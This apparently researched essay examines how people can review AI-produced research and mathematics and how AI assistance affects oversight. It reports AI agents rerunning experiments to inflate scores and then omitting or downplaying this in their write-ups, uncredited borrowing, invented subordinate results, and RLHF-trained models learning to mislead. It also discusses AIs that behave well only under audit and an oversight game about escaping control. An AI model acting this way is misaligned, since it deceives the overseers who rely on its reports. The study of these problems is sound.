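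Kirgis and colleagues discuss the experiment's limits at length. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Because both papers were bad, the experiment also cannot show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. Even those fall short of professional standards on ordinary research work, with the best scoring 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

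This kind of review would be hard to use routinely. If each review takes two working days and fifty agents each finish a paper every week, reviewing every paper would take twenty experts working full-time. These experts would also need to have spent months on the same questions, which is the work the agents are supposed to save them. People with that much knowledge would need little time to catch up if they had to take over, but a laboratory that leaves most of its research to AI will have fewer of them.

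### Faults that the paper leaves out

In October, Epoch AI published a test in which the agents' papers were more misleading (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time but had no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a recent method developed by humans, which neither model had seen.

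On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded the gains from illegitimate reruns. Fable 5's method did not help, but both models wrote as if they had succeeded.

Fable 5 and Sol had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good result. The transcripts show that both understood this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some measures, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models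 had drawn on.

An expert in the field might have recognised the borrowed methods, but no reviewer could have found Sol's reruns from the write-up alone. Epoch's researchers found them by checking the results and reading the transcripts. They could also read the transcript of the newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in its training data. Astra based its solution partly on that method without saying so, but the transcript showed it searching the code for the method's abbreviation.

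Kirgis and colleagues found nothing comparable in their agents' final papers. Their agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence did not support them. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the lead agent, which was told to double-check, caught it each time. The results may differ because Epoch's agents had a number to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy a reviewer, but the two experiments were too small, and their models and instructions too different, to confirm this.

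Epoch's result shows a limit to what better reviews can achieve. King and Worthington showed that an AI can comment on a manuscript better than a paid expert, but neither the AI nor the expert can comment on a training run that the manuscript omits. Reviewers of AI research need the code, the full list of experiments and the transcripts. A laboratory that counts a paper as reviewed once somebody has read it will therefore overestimate how much of its research has been reviewed.

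AI agents have one advantage over human researchers here, because a computer can record everything they do. Chen and colleagues had monitors compare each agent's paper with its code and search these records for cheating. Such records would reveal repeated training runs even if the agent never wrote down why it had repeated them. But the records of a six-day project are far longer than the paper, so people will probably need AI to search them, and will then have to decide how much to trust what it finds.

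## Checking and understanding AI-produced mathematics

Mathematics should be where human reviewers have the best chance of keeping pace with AI, because a reader can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it. A theorem is no weaker if fifty attempts to prove it failed first. By contrast, leaving reruns out of the write-up made GPT-5.6 Sol's training method look much better than it was. Computers can also check proofs line by line.

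In 2026, human evaluators kept pace much better with checking AI-produced mathematics than with understanding it. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, describes the difference between checking and understanding a proof in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

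### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Translating a major proof into Lean used to take a team of volunteers. AI can now write the Lean code, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and Anthropic's complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew little attention when it was finished around the start of September.

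Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant to prove. VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November, shows how the two could differ. The result concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen numbers. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half of them. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

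Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables of numbers. But in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations are needed, for some positive constant c. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than any multiple of log n, this bound exceeds any fixed power of n once n is large enough.

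In Valiant's conjecture, a computation can reuse an intermediate result as often as necessary. If the Lean definition allowed only one use of each, Lean could approve every line and the theorem would still be weaker than the one people wanted. The theorem's meaning also depends on which number systems it covers. In systems of characteristic 2, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Anthropic's *VP ≠ VNP over every field* covers those systems by using a different function, but the claim about the permanent excludes them, so a reviewer has to know which claim the Lean file contains.

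A reviewer does not have to read the whole Lean file. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the paper presenting the proof is 70 pages long and the Lean version is roughly 73,000 lines. Most of those lines are proof, which Lean has checked. People need to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on, so a specialist who knows Lean could review far more results this way than by reading the papers. But they need to read these parts carefully. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the theorem even though it applies to nothing.

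Readers who commented on Fortnow's September post thought a statement wrongly coded in Lean was more likely than a bug in Lean itself. One had the impression that such bugs appear only in adversarial examples. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find a way to exploit such a bug. That worry is reasonable, since the agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments found flaws in their scoring that no researcher had predicted. But running the proof through a second, separately written checker would remove most of the worry.

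Having two proofs of the same theorem also helps reviewers. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its proof, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours after Anthropic's. Reviewers could try to prove in Lean that the two companies' definitions are equivalent. If one company had left out a condition, the attempt would probably fail.

### A counterexample anyone can check

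A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was the easiest of the year's major results to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Some of these maps are locally reversible, meaning that two different inputs near each other never give the same output. This happens exactly when a determinant called the Jacobian is a nonzero constant. According to the conjecture, every such map is reversible everywhere.

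On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable, that breaks the rule:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from that output. A patient reader can confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof checker Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement and reports that Lean checks appeared the same day.

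None of this explains why the map exists. More than a thousand coefficients in the Jacobian have to cancel, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a polynomial. Others soon worked out a geometric explanation, and on 21 July Tao published a more elementary version on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

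The explanation starts from a cubic polynomial with three different roots. It can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors together is therefore a three-to-one map, which can't be reversed. It can still be reversed locally if the two factors share no root and their scale is fixed, because after a small change it is still clear which root belonged to the linear factor. The map must then be cut down to three dimensions without losing either property. Tao does this with a slice that turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can prove the equivalence by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

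Within a day of the announcement, other mathematicians had a good explanation of why the counterexample works, except for one step. Nobody needed an explanation to know that the conjecture was false.

### Nine readers for one proof

For the unit distance problem, human understanding came at the same time as the result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. On such a grid, the number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements that do better by a fixed power of the number of points.

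The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and commented on the proof in a companion paper released with the announcement. That paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, covers the proof and its overview in about four pages and traces the crucial ideas to earlier work by human mathematicians, so a newcomer could start there. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts told OpenAI that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample, so there may also have been less to digest.

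Review by nine specialists per result cannot be sustained if output grows much. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 huge results in OpenAI's 6 October release, and Fortnow counts 712 papers. Nine readers for each of the 372 results would mean more than 3,300 assignments, many in subjects with few specialists.

### Proofs that experts believe before they understand them

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Like some of the others, it came with a Lean version. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving this conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found that the paper had irrelevant citations, centred on a strange new construction, and was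 impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one component did, and it pieced together a sensible statement from claims all over the paper.

Few readers could have been better prepared for this proof than Moshkovitz. If she needs an AI to read it, a research team that had just switched off its AI for being untrustworthy would struggle to read anything written the same way. Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which can be fixed. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does, and he notes that human authors' early drafts are often hard to read too.

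In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen says he presumes that an OpenAI proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, partly because it supposedly has a Lean version, but that he will need some time to digest it. The proof starts where his own 2016 paper stopped, so he is already familiar with its starting point.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP followed the same course. No human mathematician had checked it when Anthropic released it, but Fortnow could outline its structure the next day. The argument splits into two cases, settling one by comparing the ranks of matrices and the other by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026) gave a similar sketch the same day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, prefacing it with "From what little I understand so far". He did not doubt that the proofs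 were correct, because the Lean versions certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

Review coverage can be very high for formalised mathematics, since a person who has confirmed the statement has good grounds to accept the result. But a Lean file shortens the catch-up lag only by keeping a successor from wasting months building on a false theorem.

### Experts who reworked an AI's proof

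Human experts have also reworked an AI's argument themselves. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either needed random choices to achieve that or were very slightly slower. Aaronson says that this had been a huge open problem for decades and that Moshkovitz had spent roughly two years on it.

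Aaronson quotes the three authors as saying that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with almost no human intellectual help. The authors carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than checking it, because it requires knowing which steps matter and which can be replaced. Researchers taking over alignment research from an AI would need to do this kind of work and also carry the research further.

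Khanna, Putterman and Song also worked under good conditions. Because the problem was so old, experts knew what a solution had to do and how earlier methods had fallen short. The three authors had one argument to rework and could presumably still ask an AI about it, whereas an alignment team that takes work back from AI agents may inherit hundreds of connected experiments on questions the agents chose. The authors could also pick a problem that interested them, while a safety team would have to work on whatever its next decision depended on.

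### Whether solving problems is only a proxy

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good measure because its solution usually contained new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years presenting, discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until there was a textbook account that a student could follow. The signatories fear that rushed announcements skip this process, and that ideas from AI will never be fully developed without mathematicians willing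 to work on them.

That process also produces the textbooks that let newcomers catch up quickly, which recent research by AI agents lacks.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter about it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Some work on problems in order to understand mathematics, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps them do so. He does not think either temperament is wrong. He agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

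In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees more sharply, arguing that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully digested. They rely on the classification of finite simple groups, for example, though it fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a verified proof by a machine as one more tool, and understanding as to some extent a luxury. The other response, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematics itself for rewarding output, as departments did by counting papers long before AI could write them.

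Nguyen is right about individual theorems. A laboratory could safely use a verified theorem that none of its staff could prove, provided they understood the statement. His example is less reassuring about whole fields. Perhaps no one has absorbed the entire classification, but people wrote its parts and could explain them to one another, whereas some of the October proofs had no human reader who understood them at all. A laboratory that may have to continue the research without its AI needs staff who understand that research.

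### Alignment research in checkable form

The most promising candidate for formal proof is the software that supports the research. Engineers could try to prove that an agent's account has no way to read the hidden test data, or that a scoring program computes exactly the formula in the study's plan. Lean began as a tool for proving this kind of claim about software. Such proofs would block some of the shortcuts agents have found, but not those that exploit accidental patterns in the data.

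Researchers can also prove theorems about idealised training or oversight, including debate. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating this kind of formal research. In principle, researchers could also prove things about a real neural network, since its weights are fixed numbers. For example, they might show that no small change to a particular input alters the output. Proving that the network never deceives anyone would first require a formal definition of deception. Specialists could compare the Lean file for VP ≠ VNP with a definition they had agreed on for decades, but nobody has such a definition for deception. Deciding whether the formal statement captures what people meant would therefore itself be a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

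A theorem about a simplified model of an AI may also fail to hold for the real AI. Suppose auditors inspect a random fraction p of an AI's work and catch all the cheating in what they inspect. The AI gains g each time it cheats unnoticed and loses L each time they catch it. Its expected gain each time it cheats is (1 − p)g − pL, which is negative whenever p is greater than g/(g + L). If L is nine times g, inspecting just over 10% of the work is enough to make the expected gain negative in this model.

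Lean could confirm that algebra in moments. But the result assumes that the AI weighs gains against losses in this way and that it can't tell which work the auditors will inspect. An AI that recognised audits would behave well during them and cheat the rest of the time, and the theorem would still be true. Finding out whether a real model can recognise audits takes experiments on that model, and people have to interpret the results.

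In complexity theory, too, a result about a model may not hold for the thing it represents. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture about ordinary computation. Fortnow explains that the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not carry over to P ≠ NP because circuits restricted to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Aaronson said the new theorem raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

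## Experiments in which AI assistance helps people judge difficult work

The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but no program can do the same for most claims in alignment research. People will have to judge those claims, probably with help from AI. The most encouraging trial comes from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases. Students with an AI assistant made roughly half as many mistakes as students without one and worked about a quarter faster. Other trials have mostly found smaller gains in accuracy, or none, and have seldom shown that people get through more work.

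More accurate verdicts are more trustworthy, but reviewers have to work faster to keep up with agents that produce more every month.

### Critique, debate and task division

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has made a model more honest. The original model answered all 1,000 questions in a test and gave false answers to 120, or 12%. After training, the rate is 4%. The agent notes in one sentence of the report that the rate covers only the questions the model answered. The trained model declined 500 questions and gave false answers to 20 of the other 500. The original model had given false answers to 22 of those same 500, so training barely changed how often the model answered them falsely. The original model had answered 402 of the 500 declined questions truthfully.

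An AI critic reads the report and lists objections. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the critic attaches each comment to a quotation from the work, so the reviewer can go straight to the passage. In this report, it might quote the sentence about scoring and object that a model can lower its rate by declining hard questions. The reviewer looks up how many questions the model declined and sees the problem. The critic might also raise a false alarm, such as objecting that 1,000 questions are too few.

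In a debate, one AI argues that the method made the model more honest and another argues that it didn't. After they exchange statements for a fixed number of rounds, a person decides which is right. The opponent would bring up the 402 questions. The defender might reply that false answers did fall from 120 to 20, and that a model that stays silent instead of lying is more honest. The judge can then see, without reading any code, that they disagree about whether silence counts as honesty. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If they are wrong, the judge may side with the more persuasive AI.

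Task division breaks the claim into smaller checks, such as whether both models got the same test, how many test questions each answered, and how many of those answers were false. A person can do each check in minutes, and an AI or another person then combines the results into a verdict. The method depends on choosing the right checks. For example, if nobody checks how many test questions each model answered, the verdict can be wrong even if all the other results are correct.

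### A trial that improved both accuracy and speed

A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In debt cases, staff at the Los Angeles court must first check more than a dozen requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case file, which averages about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had approved after this hurried review, which involved no AI, and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether.

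In the trial, the students had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Both groups worked through the same checklist, so both benefited from having the task divided. One group also saw the AI's recommendation on each item and the quotations supporting it. Average accuracy on a requirement was about 88% without the AI and 94% with it, and the average time fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

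The assistant alone scored about 93%. The students caught most of its mistakes but finished only a point ahead of it, so they must also have sometimes overruled it when it was right.

At that speed, the same people could review about 35% more. In the earlier illustration, where research output doubles every four months, this would delay the fall in review coverage by less than two months.

The work also suited the assistant, which helped most when people had to search many pages for a single fact, because they can settle that kind of question almost at once with a quotation. Working out who had owned a debt at each stage takes more reasoning, and on that task the gains were not statistically significant and both groups missed half of the few real defects. An assistant of this kind could find the sentence about scoring in the honesty report, but people couldn't use a quotation to settle whether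 declining to answer is honest.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

An assistant's quotations may be more useful than its conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's chatbot, with different groups seeing different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, people were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and selected quotations. No other form of help produced a reliable gain. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

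By a later round, the unaided accuracy of people in the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped them, and the complete output, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Most trials of AI assistance use beginners, so they may overstate how much it would help experienced alignment researchers.

Deciding which sentences people needed to see saved far more work than helping them with each one. The AI's verdict stood whenever its confidence was above a threshold, and people who were shown quotations judged the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This arrangement can help people keep up with a large volume of work, provided that the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

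In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini on a wide range of questions, including whether an AI was deceiving someone or sabotaging its task. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it could not be used to identify the cases that needed a person. Across all the tasks, combining people with the AI raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

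These deception questions are closer to alignment work than anything in the court trial. On transcripts in which an agent might have been sabotaging its task, a majority vote of human judges was right 42.2% of the time and the AI was right 57.8% of the time. People did slightly better than the AI on one other deception test, scoring 83.3% against 81.7%. People spotted patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Combining their judgments well could therefore improve on both, but the experiment did not find a way to do this.

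Xu and colleagues also tried task division on the questions the AI was least sure about. The AI broke each question into an average of about nine parts and passed a fifth of them to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but it fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These results come from only 122 questions across eight datasets, so a handful of answers could account for the changes.

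Task division made no difference on deception because the assisting AI's sub-questions didn't address it. Given a conversation about gardening, the assisting AI wrote sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An alignment reviewer who relied on such a list could check every item and never consider whether the AI was being deceptive.

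### Debate before human judges

A laboratory could show people the case for both sides instead of withholding the AI's verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this, with 507 judges in all. Each judge had to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, and by design about half of the judges started with a false belief about it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

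Guessing would have scored 50%, so debate took the judges from worse than guessing to somewhat better. It corrected some false beliefs, but more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Debate's advantage over a lone adviser is also uncertain. Each experiment had about 100 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between the final scores, although the debate group had started ten points lower.

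Judges had some idea of when they were right. Of the people who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% were that confident, so a laboratory that accepted only their verdicts would need another way to settle nearly three-quarters of its disputes. A vote among several judges, weighted by confidence, was correct 65.3% of the time, while group discussion did not improve accuracy.

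None of these methods saves time. A vote requires several people to judge each claim, and a debate gives each of them as many as 600 more words to read.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a lone adviser. The adviser reduced accuracy most among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, from 65.5% to 52.6% when it argued against their initial view.

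Debate did not help in the DeepMind trial. People who saw the AI argue both sides were right 64.9% of the time, no better than those without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that the amount of text discouraged people, since the debates were twice as long as any other form of help. Carro's debaters had a strict word limit, which may partly explain why they did better.

In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Unlike those judges, an alignment reviewer can usually open every file but lacks the time or expertise to make sense of it all.

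### Critics find more flaws without saving time

Trials of critique have mostly counted the flaws people find. In the most recent, *ExCritique* (2026), participants looked for faults in AI-generated explanations during a short, timed task. Those who used an interactive display found more faulty examples in the same time than those with a simpler tool. This is a gain in speed, but it came from a better display of the material rather than from an AI critic's objections.

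Early evidence on AI critics was less favourable on speed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people identified more flaws in an answer when they could see a model's criticisms. They took about as long as before, or slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down. The additional flaws included serious ones, but the largest increase was in minor ones.

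McAleese and colleagues then trained AI critics to review computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Jain and colleagues describe the result as mixed, because the critic outperformed individual people but a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

### When help makes people surer of a wrong answer

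Giving reviewers more time to check does not necessarily fix their mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got the AI's suggestions about what to look up.

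The suggestions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. Ten others who never saw any AI output also scored 73%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them unread would have done at least as well as people who spent about 16 hours on research. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for each correct answer.

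Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one of the AI's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. A reviewer of the honesty report could make the same mistake by confirming that 20 out of 500 is 4% and then accepting the report's conclusion.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people spent about seven minutes on each question. Seeing arguments for both answers did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, which fits the idea that an opposing argument protects people from a confident mistake.

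Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading comprehension and by 18.3% on programming, while the model got no better at either task. Nobody had tried to make the model misleading, but it had learned to be convincing because people reward answers that convince them.

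That seems to conflict with Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters improve judgement, but Khan's debaters had opponents. Recchia and colleagues note that in Khan's experiments, a stronger adviser with no opponent made judges less accurate. An opponent may not be enough to keep judges accurate once developers use their verdicts for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their rewards less than models given standard training. But it concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. The judge in that experiment was a weaker AI, so it is unclear how a person would have fared.

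Reviewers can also go wrong because they trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Goddard and colleagues from 2012 on when it occurs, and a later review which found that it worsens when people have more to think about. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Alignment reviewers clearing a backlog of mostly sound reports would be in much the same position.

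Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

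A gain in speed can even hide the problem. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answering questions about long videos finished about 24% faster with an AI assistant than without one, even though the assistant was deceiving them. With short videos they saved no time, perhaps because some grew suspicious and checked. A laboratory that measured only its reviewers' speed would have counted the long-video result as a success.

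### Tests on real research

Almost all of these trials used questions with known answers, and most participants spent minutes on each one. Kirgis and colleagues' experts needed days to grade a single AI-written paper. The law students come closest to trained reviewers, but they were looking for facts in documents, whereas an alignment reviewer often has to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

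A few researchers have begun to study assisted judgement of real papers. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a submission to the ICLR conference with the help of the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they all relied on the same critique, a concern the study also raises. The study covered one submission and had no correct score to compare against, so it can't show whether they judged better.

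*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a better test, a randomised pilot with 50 students. Each will write a review alone and then either receive AI feedback or keep working unaided for the same amount of time. The pilot will measure whether the feedback helps them find major problems without leading them to report false ones.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) already provides the most suitable material for a test on alignment research. It takes descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and uses AI to add one flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The altered experiment might measure something other than what it is meant to test, or give one method an unfair advantage. The honesty report has a flaw of this kind.

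The benchmark tests AI judges, which are not yet reliable enough to judge work alone. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version of a pair in both orders of presentation 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a reviewer normally sees only one version. When Opus 5 scored each version separately, it gave the sound one a higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

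The models' mistakes suggest how an AI critic might mislead a person. Models often noticed the flaw but excused it, for example because the flawed design followed common practice or described its procedure in more detail. A critic that did this with the honesty report would point out that the score leaves out declined questions, then assure the reviewer that this is normal. Models did much better when the researchers told them that one design had a flaw and what type it was. Reviewers could give a critic similar instructions, but a critic told to expect a flaw may also report one in a sound experiment.

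Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning examine 210 of the pairs, but only to check that the flaws were real. These people knew that every pair contained a flawed version, so their answers do not show how well a reviewer would do unaided. To test that with the same material, researchers could show similar people one description at a time without telling them whether it contains a flaw, give half of the reviewers an AI critic, and record all the reviewers' mistakes and how long they take.

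## Whether assisted oversight holds as the capability gap widens

That experiment would show how well reviewers do with the help of today's AI. Their results could get worse as the research agents become more capable, because the reviewers would stay the same. One proposed remedy is a chain of oversight in which people check an AI system slightly more capable than they are, that system checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the agents that do the research. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated that such a chain would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the task, with a gap of 400 rating points between the first overseer and the strongest system.

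### Rating overseers like chess players

The Elo system, which chess players use, turns the difference between two ratings into a probability. If an overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

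Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. They had models play four games against each other and gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once extra ability stopped helping. Programs that the models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

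In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion and votes which player is secretly eliminating them. In debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and picks a side. In the coding game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another has to determine whether the program contains one. The last game is a role-play in which one model tries to escape a fictional company's control, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

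Greater general ability made models better overseers in all four games, though only slightly in the coding game, where the model hiding the flaw improved much more. In Mafia, the villagers improved more than their hidden opponent. The debaters' ratings stayed flat, as expected when a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. Ratings for escaping in the role-play hardly changed either, but acting out an escape is very different from attempting one. The narrator's habits may also have affected the outcome, since the same invented scientist appears in 12% of the transcripts.

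### How errors compound along a chain

The model treats the chain as a series of games, each between an overseer and a somewhat stronger system. If the overseer wins, the stronger system is trusted to oversee the next one. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so its chance of success is the product of the overseers' chances of winning. If each of ten overseers has a 95% chance of winning, the chain has about a 60% chance of success.

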